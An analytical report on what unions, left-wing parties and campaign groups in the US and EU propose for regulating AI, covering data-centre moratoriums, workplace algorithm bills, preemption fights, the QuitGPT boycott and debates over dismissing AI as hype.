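# What the left proposes for regulating AI, and which proposals have a chance of becoming law

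## Who the left is here and what it can ask the law to do

Left-wing proposals on artificial intelligence (AI) are mostly about power and money. They concern who may use software to hire, watch and dismiss people, who pays for the electricity used by data centres (the warehouses of computers that run AI), and who keeps the profits. Unions, parties and campaign groups in the United States and the European Union have drafted laws on all of these. They disagree about which laws to ask for, and a few doubt that AI needs its own laws.

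In this report, "the left" means trade unions; social-democratic, green and radical-left parties; the progressive wing of the US Democrats; and the campaign groups and writers allied with them. The label is loose, because some of the campaign groups call themselves non-partisan and hostility to AI also comes from the right. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) reports that the Republicans Ron DeSantis and Josh Hawley have grown more critical of the technology.

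### Who wants what

The AFL-CIO, a federation of 65 American unions, called for strong AI rules at its convention in June 2026. Delegates told politicians in a resolution that they could stand with Big Tech or with working people, but not both. But the federation's president, Liz Shuler, opposes a halt to data centre construction.

The reason is that members of some of her unions build data centres. North America's Building Trades Unions represents more than 3 million workers and is among the most vocal supporters of data centres, according to the University of Cincinnati's *Growth of data centers and AI expose tensions in organized labor* (2026). Construction unions have fought milder measures too. Fortune (2026) reported that unions had worked against proposed standards in Illinois that would have made data centres supply their own energy, and against ending a sales tax exemption in Virginia.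 But the unions of nurses, university professors and flight attendants back a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to stop data centre construction, according to Truthout's *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI*. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) describes the split as blue-collar against white-collar, which is roughly right, though flight attendants don't fit it well.

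Some unions also have ties to the AI companies. The American Federation of Teachers is setting up a training centre with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and activists in the union complain that its leaders never held an informed debate among members about the idea.

Nearly all unions dislike management by software. In a union survey of 1,200 workers broadcast by WLRN (2026), 95% wanted people rather than AI to decide on hiring, firing and pay, and 94% wanted to know whether AI was monitoring them. The questions were easy to say yes to, and a union asked them, so the results are little evidence of how much workers would give up for such rules. But they help explain why electricians and nurses can campaign together on automated management while they fight over data centres.

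Among progressive politicians in the US, Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez want the construction halt. Representative Ro Khanna does not go that far and instead proposes hiring a million Americans for public works and technical training, according to Axios' *Inside the Democratic resistance on AI*. These progressives have disagreed more with their party's leadership than with each other. Heer (2025), in *Corporate Democrats Are Foolishly Surrendering the AI Fight*, complained that the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had put business-friendly members on a new AI commission. Heer is a partisan in this dispute, and his column is dated, since by June 2026 many Democrats with presidential ambitions were calling for more regulation. In the European Parliament, social democrats, greens and the radical left together hold about a third of the seats, so they can pass nothing without votes from the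 centre-right.

Campaign groups have no members waiting for construction work, and many focus on a single kind of right. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) works on privacy and civil liberties. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2025) worked with members of Congress on a bill against discriminatory algorithms. Amba Kak co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. She thinks the coalition for regulation is broader than before, but that its members will agree more easily on what they oppose than on what they want.

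### Seven responses

What they want comes down to some mixture of the following.

- Dismiss AI: Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's book *The AI Con* (2025) treats much of what companies sell under the name as hype.
- Boycott it: the QuitGPT campaign asks people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions.
- Halt it: Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would stop data centre construction until federal safeguards exist.
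- Regulate its use: Senator Edward Markey's No Robot Bosses Act would stop employers from leaving dismissals mainly to software.
- Restrict the data: his Stop Spying Bosses Act would limit what employers may collect about their staff.
- Police market power: Senator Elizabeth Warren has long sought to break up the largest technology companies.
- Tax it or own it: Warren has proposed a tax on AI companies and data centres, and others would give the public shares in the companies through a sovereign wealth fund, a state investment fund whose returns go to the treasury or to citizens.

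Boycotting AI requires no legislation, and dismissing it requires little. The other five positions need a law or a court. People combine these positions freely (Heer suspects that AI is a financial bubble and wants it regulated anyway), but some are hard to reconcile. A campaigner who says the technology barely works will have trouble arguing that it is about to abolish millions of jobs. "Halt" also covers two demands. The left usually uses "moratorium" to mean stopping the building of data centres until stated conditions are met, while a pause stops the development of more capable AI models.

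### Terms that recur

An automated decision system is software that makes or recommends a decision about a person. In 2021 a 63-year-old delivery driver learned from an automated email that he had lost his job after an algorithm judged his performance. When he appealed, he received more automated emails. For cases like his, many of the proposals would require human review, which means that a person must check the decision before it takes effect or on appeal.

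Algorithmic management is a wider category, covering the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate, pay or discipline workers. It includes a warehouse computer that sets each picker's hourly target and flags whoever falls behind, even if a supervisor decides how to respond. How common it is depends heavily on the definition. In its resolution *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), the European Parliament asked for new rules and cited estimates ranging from a quarter of EU companies to 80%. It also cited a narrower and more useful figure, that computer programs monitor the performance of 26.5% of workers in the EU.

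The EU's AI Act applies only to software that meets its definition of AI, and Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, point out that some management tools fall outside it. A simple program that docks points for lateness can get someone fired even though it contains no AI. The European Parliament therefore asked for a definition based on function, which would cover any automated system that monitors workers or makes decisions about them.

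Surveillance pricing means using a customer's personal data to set the price that customer is charged. For example, a grocery app might charge more to a shopper whose history shows that she never compares prices. Surveillance wages are wages set using a worker's personal data.

A private right of action lets a person sue under a law without waiting for a regulator. A Massachusetts woman used one after a tenant-scoring algorithm turned her down for a flat in 2021, despite 16 years of rent paid on time. She alleged discrimination by race and income, and reached a settlement. Without that right, she would have needed a public agency with the staff and the will to take up her complaint.

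Preemption means that federal law overrides US state laws. A June 2026 draft bill in the House of Representatives would have preempted state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

### A full programme: Markey's agenda

Senator Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the most complete list of this kind, the *AI Accountability Agenda*, on 10 July 2026. The agenda has six headings, and under each it describes a threat, tells the story of someone the threat has hurt (the driver and the tenant above are two of them) and proposes bills.

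| Heading | Bills | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | No Robot Bosses Act, Stop Spying Bosses Act, Warehouse Worker Protection Act | Bar employers from relying primarily on software to hire, fire or promote; limit the data they collect on staff; ban dangerous speed quotas |
| Children and teenagers | Youth AI Privacy Act, COPPA 2.0 | Ban advertising to children inside chatbots and targeted advertising to them online; limit what a chatbot remembers about a minor; let families delete a child's data |
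| Civil rights | AI Civil Rights Act, Eliminating BIAS Act | Require independently audited checks for discrimination before an algorithm helps decide on jobs, education or healthcare; put a civil rights office in every federal agency that uses, funds or oversees AI |
| Healthcare | Right to Override Act | Make hospitals and health plans let staff overrule an AI system, and protect those who disagree with it |
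| Data centres | AI Environmental Impacts Act, Protecting Communities from Data Center Impacts Act | Make companies report energy use and environmental effects; require a federal certificate before construction |
| Wealth | Equal Tax Act | Tax investment income like wages for people making more than $1 million |

Most of these proposals regulate how AI is used and restrict data. Markey offers no bill to break up companies or give the public a stake in them. His tax would fall on rich investors whether or not they own shares in AI companies, so it is a general tax reform, and AI is a new argument for it.

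He would set conditions on data centres, whereas Sanders would halt their development. To get its certificate, a developer would have to pay for new grid infrastructure, supply new clean energy and storage to meet the site's needs, and commit to high labour standards. The labour condition looks like an offer to the construction unions, but it may not be enough for them, since unions fought the Illinois proposal on energy supply.

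The effect of the No Robot Bosses Act depends heavily on how the word "primarily" is interpreted. An employer whose manager approves each of the software's recommendations in a few seconds could claim that a person made the decision. Other provisions would partly close this gap by requiring employers to disclose the system, evaluate its effects on workers before using it, and let employees appeal to a human being. In its resolution, the European Parliament addressed the same problem by asking that the human reviewer have the competence, training and authority to correct the system.

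The two bills on this agenda that have advanced both protect children. When Senator Markey's office (2026) announced the agenda, COPPA 2.0 had passed the Senate by unanimous consent, while the data centre certificate was only a discussion draft. The Youth AI Privacy Act followed with a unanimous vote in the Senate Commerce Committee on 5 August, the office reported.

### States, Congress and the threat of preemption

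American unions and campaigners have often gone to the states first. Overriding a governor's veto usually takes a supermajority, so a single governor can block a bill that the legislature has passed. In Maine, unions supported a bill to study restrictions on data centres until lawmakers added a temporary ban. The unions then withdrew their support and Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed the bill, according to E&E News' *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*. Governors can also bargain over the text. Heer cites a report that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, took an AI safety bill that the legislature had passed and replaced its wording with language the industry preferred.

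Congress can legislate for the whole country, but a bill needs both chambers and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. Congress can also undo state laws. In 2025, Republicans tried and failed to put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a budget bill. President Trump then went ahead without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes the steps his administration took. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and cut states with "onerous" laws off from some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as preempted where it conflicts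 with federal regulation.

EPIC answered each time that neither a president nor the commission can nullify a state law. That is surely right about the executive order, since an order to federal officials does not repeal state law. But even an unlawful threat can push a state to back down. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026 with a weaker law based on giving notice, before any court had ruled on the suits brought by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. It is hard to say whether the suits caused the change, because Governor Jared Polis had voiced doubts about the original law when he signed it in 2024.

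The wording of any federal override matters more to the left than its existence. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. It would leave alone state rules for deployers, meaning those who use AI. Deployers include employers, so most of what unions want from the states would survive unless courts read "developer" broadly. In November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws and leave stronger ones in place. Senator Markey's States' Right to Regulate AI Act would go further and protect the states outright. The question passes in January 2027 to a House with a Democratic majority.

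### Brussels

The main obstacle in the EU comes at the start of the process, because the European Commission, the EU's executive, has a near monopoly on proposing laws. The European Parliament can only ask it for a proposal, under Article 225 of the EU's governing treaty. *Parliament's right of legislative initiative* (2020) explains that the Commission may refuse but must give reasons.

The Parliament made such a request on algorithmic management in December 2025, by 451 votes to 45 with 153 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament demands protections against algorithmic management at work*. Winning a majority of that size required a concession to the centre-right European People's Party, whose Polish member led the work. The group had the word "legislative" struck out, so the Parliament asked only for a "proposal", as Agence Europe's *European Parliament called on European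 Commission for a 'proposal'* noted. The Commission replied in March 2026 that it remained committed to answering such requests with a legislative act, pending consultation, and that it would concentrate on enforcing existing law and add "targeted complementary measures" where necessary. A parliamentary source quoted in Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* (2026) called this "real doublespeak".

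Labour law has a further stage, in which the Commission must consult the European federations of unions and employers twice before proposing anything. The two sides may choose to negotiate their own agreement instead. The new rules may be included in a Quality Jobs Act. The European Trade Union Confederation asked for binding legislation. BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, warned against excessive regulation that could harm competitiveness, according to *Towards a quality jobs act* (Pape, 2026). The European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) dates the second round to July. At the end of November, the responsible commissioner, Roxana Mînzatu, still hoped the Commission would adopt the proposal in early December.

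That would only begin the legislative process. The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must then agree on a text. If the text is a directive, each member state must also write it into national law. The EU adopted its directive on platform work (delivery riders, drivers and others who get their jobs through an app) in October 2024 and gave member states about two years to write it into national law.

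### Collective agreements

Unions can also bypass legislatures and bargain with employers directly. A collective agreement can limit monitoring or require human review in one company or a whole industry, and no governor can veto it. But it binds only those who sign it, and only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union.

Aloisi and De Stefano, both labour lawyers, want EU law to strengthen this route. They argue that telling workers about a system shortly before it is installed gives them no real influence, so bargaining should cover whether to introduce it and how to design it. They cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers improved job quality and preserved the productivity gains. The sample is small, and the experiment tested consultation, a weaker arrangement than bargaining and one that Aloisi and De Stefano consider insufficient. The result is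 still evidence against employers' fear that giving workers a say must reduce output. The Parliament's resolution left room for both routes by allowing member states to let unions and employers use collective agreements to carry out the EU's rules or add to them.

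## The case for dismissing or boycotting AI

People who dismiss AI and people who boycott it both refuse to take the companies' word for their products, but their objections can differ. Some say the products don't work, or work much worse than advertised. Others say nobody should use them, however well they work, because of who sells them, what went into them or what employers do with them. Many critics make both arguments. Better models can disprove the first argument, but they don't answer the second and may strengthen it.

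### The con, the reverse centaur and the bubble

*The AI Con*, by Bender and Hanna, makes the fullest argument for dismissal. Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Hanna directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute. They call artificial intelligence "a bill of goods you are being sold to line someone's pockets", and they object to the name because it invites people to imagine a mind behind the software. Bender likes to replace it with "SALAMI", an acronym for machine-learning methods, and ask whether the SALAMI understands.

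The joke is based on a theory of language. A large language model, the kind of system that runs ChatGPT, learns from enormous amounts of text which words are likely to come next. Bender argues that text is only form, that meaning connects words to things in the world, and that a system trained only on text therefore cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets. In 2021 she and three co-authors called such systems "stochastic parrots" in a paper that has been cited about 8,000 times.

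If she is right, fluent output is poor evidence of competence, because the reader supplies the meaning. Relying on it in a hospital would be dangerous. Bender and Hanna object most to the products already in use in healthcare, education, government and policing, which they describe as unreliable, unjust and dangerous. They don't reject every use of machine learning (Bender accepts well-defined tools such as spell-checkers). They predict that AI will make workers' jobs a lot worse rather than replace them.

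In a lecture at the University of Washington, *The Reverse-Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI* (2025), the science fiction writer and digital rights activist Cory Doctorow argued that AI can't do your job, but a salesman can convince your boss that it can. The boss then fires you and installs AI that fails at the work. Jacobin's *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI* (2026) describes real examples of this sales pitch, advertisements in San Francisco that urge employers to stop hiring humans. Doctorow concludes that critics who warn that AI is about to replace everybody help the salesman by repeating his pitch.

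His title comes from automation theory. On his blog, Pluralistic, Doctorow defines a centaur as a person assisted by a machine, and a reverse centaur as a person who assists one. His example is a summer reading guide that the publisher Hearst put out in 2025, which was full of books a chatbot had made up. A reverse centaur's job shrinks to catching the machine's mistakes, and nobody caught the ones in the guide.

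Doctorow also thinks the money will run out. He says technology companies must keep convincing investors that they will grow, and that AI is their current story for doing so. The prospect of a crash doesn't reassure him, because he expects that employers will by then have dismissed productive workers whom they can't easily find and rehire, leaving nobody to do the work when the loss-making tools disappear. The left-wing magazine N+1 made a more sweeping prediction in the autumn of 2025, that the bubble would burst and that technical progress, which it thought was already slowing, would stall.

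OpenAI shows some signs of financial strain. CTech, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the company missed internal targets for users and revenue, and that its chief financial officer warned colleagues it could struggle to pay for the computing capacity it had committed to unless growth sped up. A crash would prove Doctorow right about the investors, but it wouldn't show that the software was useless, because companies can overpay for something that works.

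The artists' objection doesn't depend on how well AI works. Since the first days of the image generator Midjourney, illustrators such as Molly Crabapple have protested that companies trained their models on artists' work without asking. An illustrator will lose more commissions to a model that imitates her well than to one that imitates her badly, so this complaint grows stronger as the technology improves. Aftermath's complaint that businesses are forcing AI on workers and customers who mostly dislike it doesn't depend on how well AI works either, because it is about who decides whether to use it.

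### Whether it works

The claim about performance has held up poorly. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, up from about one hour in March 2025. The stall that N+1 described did not happen, and it is no longer safe to tell programmers that AI can't do their jobs. However, METR's tasks are largely software tasks with checkable answers, so they don't represent every job.

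Doctorow's warning about managers still holds in a narrower form, because an employer can buy a capable system and use it for something it does badly. Brian Merchant, a technology journalist and one of the left's best-known AI critics, takes roughly this view. He told the Carnegie Endowment that he would not call AI useless and that it can write code. *The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted*, Hayes's interview with Merchant, starts from the premise that a technology need not work particularly well to remake the world.

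AI systems can also be capable without being reliable. A system that completes a long task half the time may be very useful to a programmer who can test the result, but unfit for a decision about benefits that nobody will check. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised language models for years, calls for a boycott because of this unreliability in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026). He does not speak for any left-wing organisation. He thinks current models are too unreliable rather than too clever, and that companies have connected them to the internet anyway. He fears engineered pathogens and attacks on infrastructure, though he does not expect human extinction. He would end the boycott once the companies had made their systems trustworthy, and he calls it a last resort because he has lost faith that the US government will act.

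### Refusal at work and at home

Bender and Hanna recommend "strategic refusal", which means saying no when a company asks people for their data or wants them to use its AI products. They also recommend mockery, which Bender told GeekWire gets people out of the habit of accepting inflated claims. According to HASTAC's *CBR* (2026), a review of their book's last chapter, they place refusal in a tradition of resistance that runs from the Luddites through Black, Indigenous and feminist movements. They say that anyone in a position to resist should do so.

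Many people can't boycott AI on their own. A nurse, for example, can't cancel her hospital's subscription to a diagnostic system, so she has to act with other workers to refuse it. Bender and Hanna point to unions, including National Nurses United, whose contracts require employers to tell workers about AI tools and allow workers to reject them. Because these contracts are enforceable, this kind of refusal is closer to regulation than to a consumer boycott.

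The largest consumer boycott of an AI product so far has been QuitGPT, which a loose group of activists started against ChatGPT in January 2026. Public records had shown that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a fundraising group that supports President Trump, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*.

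The campaign began growing quickly at the end of February. The Trump administration declared OpenAI's rival Anthropic a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to supply the Pentagon without limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Within hours, OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon.

QuitGPT's organisers set out their demands in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with Psst.org, a non-profit that helps technology workers disclose information. They demanded that OpenAI's executives stop all donations to Trump and to the technology industry's political funds, and that the company refuse to let anyone use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. The organisers said they would stop only after verifying that OpenAI had complied.

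QuitGPT's organisers direct people to other AI services, including smaller ones such as Lumo and Confer as well as Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, according to Euronews (2026). They say they are not an anti-AI movement. The boycott is deliberately narrow. The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman, an early promoter, argues that boycotts succeed when they are narrow and easy, with one clear target and good alternatives. QuitGPT is therefore a dispute about one company's politics, and support for it is a poor measure of how many people reject AI.

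Organisers counted about 17,000 sign-ups early on, 2.5 million by the beginning of March and 4.5 million by the time of the Psst.org interview. The last number covers people who joined through social media or a petition. The organisers estimate that a little over 200,000 subscriptions were actually cancelled, and say this cut OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion. Psst.org did not verify either figure, and OpenAI was then privately held, so it had no daily share price. At $20 a month, 200,000 subscriptions bring in $48 million a year, so the organisers seem to have multiplied the lost revenue by about thirty.

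Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates app usage, provides better measurements. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% on Saturday 28 February compared with the previous day. QuitGPT's organisers put the rise at almost 600%. One-star reviews rose by 775% and downloads fell by 13%. The following Monday, Claude had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

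Those are changes in daily flows, though, and ChatGPT's total audience barely changed. Its daily users in the US were only 2% lower than the week before, and its worldwide daily users rose by 3% on the Monday. Sensor Tower's data also can't be used to separate the campaign's effect from that of the news, and many people who deleted the app that weekend may never have heard of QuitGPT.

Alberto calculates in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* that if a far larger boycott drew away ten million users, one in twenty of them paying, OpenAI would lose about $10 million a month. Over a year, that is 0.4% of the $30 billion it hoped to earn in 2026. Competition had already done more damage. ChatGPT's share of the US market for mobile AI apps fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026, before the campaign had got going.

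OpenAI kept growing, passing one billion active users in July, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026) reported that by December the company had 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers. The 50 million subscribers OpenAI announced in February did not include business customers, so the paying base has not necessarily doubled.

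The boycott had more effect on OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon than on its revenue. Within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and the company reopened it. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) describes new terms that prohibit intentional use of OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans, restrict the use of commercially purchased data such as phone locations, and bar the military's intelligence agencies from using the systems unless the parties amend the contract again.

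Lawyers doubted that anyone could enforce all of this, and the new surveillance terms didn't cover autonomous weapons. QuitGPT can't claim full credit for the concession, because many OpenAI employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic and some researchers had publicly criticised the deal. Still, customers and staff together got a large company to change a military contract in under a week, much faster than any legislature acts. But the two parties to the contract can reverse the change, and it doesn't bind any other AI company.

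### Does dismissal leave anything to regulate?

A few weeks before the Pentagon affair, the left had begun arguing about its own attitude to AI. In *The left is missing out on AI*, an essay in the newsletter Transformer, Kagan-Kans (2026) accused left-wing intellectuals of deciding to hate, mock and ignore the technology. He quoted The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and N+1, which all described chatbots as machines that merely predict or rearrange words. He traced the idea to Bender and also found it in Doctorow, who has called AI a "spicy autocomplete machine".

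Kagan-Kans objects that describing a mechanism tells you little about what it can do. Predicting one word is simple, but training a system to predict words across trillions of cases may force it to build some representation of the world those words describe. Developers now also train models to work through problems in steps and to give answers that people prefer, so "predicts the next word" may not even fully describe them. He compares people who dismiss AI to climate sceptics who point out that carbon dioxide is only 0.04% of the atmosphere, which is true but doesn't show that the gas traps little heat.

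He adds that Bender's claim about meaning is one of principle, so no improvement in the models could count against it. That seems correct, and it limits the theory's usefulness, because someone can accept that a language model understands nothing and still need to know whether it can do a paralegal's work.

Kagan-Kans argues that by dismissing AI, the left lets others write the rules. If AI is fake, the left only has to expose it, and if the bubble will burst by itself, the left doesn't have to do even that. Kagan-Kans also worries that the left will forgo AI tools. Among American political consultants, 44% of Republicans use AI daily for work, compared with 28% of Democrats.

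This argument is too strong as a matter of logic. Software that fails can need more regulation than software that works, as with a tenant-scoring program that turns down reliable tenants. If Doctorow is right that bosses fire people because of a sales pitch, that is an argument for human review and for protection against dismissal. But people who think AI is a con can't easily support measures that only make sense if AI is powerful. If the con is about to collapse, there is no reason to tax its profits or take a public stake in it. Kagan-Kans's point about priorities is stronger, since few politicians will spend years on a statute for a technology they expect to vanish.

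He accepts that the industry damaged its own credibility by promoting cryptocurrencies and that a financial crash is entirely possible. He also exempts many politicians, including Bernie Sanders, from the charge. His evidence comes from magazines, books and social media, so it applies mainly to writers.

Merchant's reply, *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*, focuses on public opinion and political action. Polls show Americans are more worried than enthusiastic about AI. Local coalitions are fighting data centres and often winning. Bills to restrain AI have won majority support in New York, Colorado and California, and the public supported the actors and screenwriters who went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Merchant credits left-wing criticism for much of this, though he concedes that AI companies' chief executives helped by promising to automate everyone's job. He suspects that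 people who accuse the left of ignorance want to change the terms of the debate.

Merchant and Kagan-Kans are mostly talking about different people. An essayist at N+1 can be wrong about language models without stopping a union negotiator in California from drafting a clause. Merchant's list also mixes different kinds of success. Polls that show worry about AI don't show support for a left-wing programme, since many conservatives are worried too. Two of his three states, Colorado and (reportedly) New York, weakened the measures their legislatures first passed.

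Catherine Bracy's *The Critics are Right* mostly sides with Kagan-Kans. Her view is notable because her organisation, TechEquity, leads a coalition of more than 40 labour, civil rights and consumer groups that lobbies for AI rules in California. She says that dismissing AI is widespread in her own field, and that it makes no political difference whether AI ever matches human intelligence. In her view, AI is already changing people's lives, so the left needs a story, an agenda and some picture of a better outcome.

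Bracy thinks the left's recent gains owe a lot to how badly the AI industry behaves. The left talks about "algorithmic bias" and "surveillance capitalism", while the right talks about children, relationships and the dignity of work, which is where most people encounter AI. After attending the conference that produced the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a cross-party statement, she wondered why she had never met most of the other people there. She also blames a lack of money, but thinks that even a well-funded campaign could not explain why AI matters to people's lives after conceding that it is unimportant.

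Her claim that AI's ultimate power doesn't matter holds for much of what unions want. A rule that a person must review any firing makes sense however capable the software is. The claim is less true of a public wealth fund or a tax meant to replace lost wages, because how large either should be depends heavily on how much work AI takes over and how much profit it makes. The left will have trouble choosing a size for either if it declines to form a view on that.

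### What 33 parliaments talk about

*Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) provides much broader evidence on whether left-wing politicians have disengaged from AI. It covers 1,514,950 speeches by members of 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. Keyword searches in many languages found 19,411 speeches that might concern AI, and a language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, classified 5,317 of those as connecting AI to work.

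The model then labelled each speech by whether the speaker treated AI as a threat to workers, an opportunity or both, and by what the speaker wanted done about it. It did not receive the speaker's party. Chueri and Törnberg compared its labels with a human coder's on 538 speeches. The labels matched 97.8% of the time on whether a speech was about AI and work, and agreement on threats and remedies was somewhat lower but still good.

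The percentages below are each type of remedy's share of all the remedies speakers mentioned. The most common topic under each type comes from a looser, exploratory analysis.

| Remedy | Share of mentions | Most common topic |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | 55.2% | Growth and national investment |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% | Copyright and protection of creative work and media |
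| Training | 20.6% | Retraining employees |
| Compensation | 2.3% | Income support |

Members of parliament mentioned promoting AI about two and a half times as often as restraining it. Copyright and creative work made up 36.1% of what they said about regulation, compared with 13.0% for algorithmic management, platform work and human oversight combined. They rarely mentioned compensating people who lose out, although earlier research on automation had led political scientists to expect it.

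About nine in ten radical-left speeches that took a clear view described AI as a threat to work, and the radical left most often proposed regulation as the remedy. Greens also mostly saw a threat, but they split evenly between regulating AI and promoting it. Social democrats mentioned threat and opportunity about equally often but favoured promotion overall. Conservatives, liberals and Christian democrats mostly saw opportunity. The radical right did too, even though workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for radical-right parties.

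The left would presumably talk about AI less if it had written the technology off. Greens and the radical left did have the lowest estimated rates of speech on AI and work, but the differences between party families were small and within the margin of error. Mass job losses were the leading theme among the threats, and people who think the technology is empty would be unlikely to warn about them. The coding isn't conclusive, because a speaker who shared Doctorow's view, that bosses will sack people for the sake of a machine that fails, would also count as seeing a threat. The social democrats, usually the largest party on the left, lean towards promoting AI, which is a more serious problem for anyone hoping for regulation than dismissal is.

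Chueri and Törnberg compared parties of the same family and country and found that those in government talked more about opportunity and investment, while those in opposition talked more about threats and rules. They don't claim that taking office causes the difference. Speeches are also an imperfect guide to law, which also depends on coalitions, courts and lobbying. Even in 2026, AI and work took up less than 1% of parliamentary speech. The data cover only national parliaments, so they leave out the European Parliament and the American state legislatures, where unions and their allies have put much of their effort.

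## The case for halting data centres and AI development

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would freeze the construction of AI data centres nationwide until Congress passed the safeguards its sponsors want. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026 as S. 4214, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version, H.R. 9442, three months later.

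### What the bill would stop, and until when

A site counts as an AI data centre under the bill if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill doesn't define. A site also counts, whatever software it runs, if it can draw more than 20 megawatts (roughly the average demand of 16,000 American homes) and either has liquid cooling or can deliver 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers. AI chips tend to need that kind of power and cooling, so inspectors could apply this test without finding out what the computers do. The test would probably also cover some large sites that do other work, such as scientific computing.

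Once the bill became law, nobody could start building such a site, continue building one or upgrade one. Existing data centres could keep running with their current equipment. The Secretary of Energy would publish quarterly reports on each site's energy, water, noise, wages and finances, and could use subpoenas and inspections to check the information.

The halt has no end date. Before building could resume, Congress would have to pass one or more laws that secure the following:

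- **Approval of products.** The federal government reviews AI products before their release, to ensure that they are safe and effective and do not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- **A share of the gains.** Government policies prevent AI from displacing workers, and the public shares in the wealth of the AI companies.
- **Conditions on new data centres.** They do not raise consumers' bills, worsen climate change, harm the environment or receive subsidies. Affected communities can refuse them, and the jobs they create are union jobs with strong labour standards.

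One of those laws would also have to say expressly that the moratorium is over.

These terms make the bill a bargaining demand as well as an act of opposition, since Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez accept that construction will resume once the terms are met. Companies can currently keep building when Congress deadlocks over AI, but under the bill a deadlock would stop them. Companies that prefer no federal rules would therefore have a reason to lobby for some.

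However, the bill would provide that leverage only once it became law, and a Congress willing to pass it could probably pass the safeguards directly. A later Congress could also repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions. For now, the list is mainly a starting position for negotiations.

The moratorium bill has attracted few supporters in Congress. The Senate version had no cosponsors in April, according to Legisletter's *S. 4214* (2026), and LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) records no action on it since Sanders introduced it and it was referred to the Commerce Committee the same day. Nine representatives joined Ocasio-Cortez in the House. Her announcement, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), replaces the phrase "the future of humanity" in Sanders's announcement with "long-term economic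 and social stability", which suggests that she expected the more down-to-earth wording to appeal to more people. When Sanders launched the bill, the Associated Press judged it unlikely to advance in either chamber, in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*. Both versions lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, and the sponsors will then have to reintroduce them.

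### Why its supporters want a halt

Electricity bills are the complaint that most voters can check for themselves. A utility that serves a new data centre may have to build power lines and substations, and can recover the cost through the rates that all its customers pay. "It doesn't go to the developer," resident Lorraine McAvoy told local media, as quoted in Fortune (2026). *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers* (Cohen, 2026) cites a projection that data centres will use between 9.5% and 15.3% of US electricity by 2030. A halt would let regulators settle who pays before utilities build the lines. But regulators could also change the rates without a halt, and Senators Chris Van Hollen and Cory Booker back a bill that would make data centres cover their own energy costs.

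The argument about water depends more on location. Independence County in Arkansas halted data centres through 2031 because its water supply is limited, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026), a bulletin from a project that tracks local opposition. Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, wants a statewide halt partly because the state already faces cuts to its water supply. These are good reasons for a halt in Arizona or one Arkansas county, but they do little to justify a national one.

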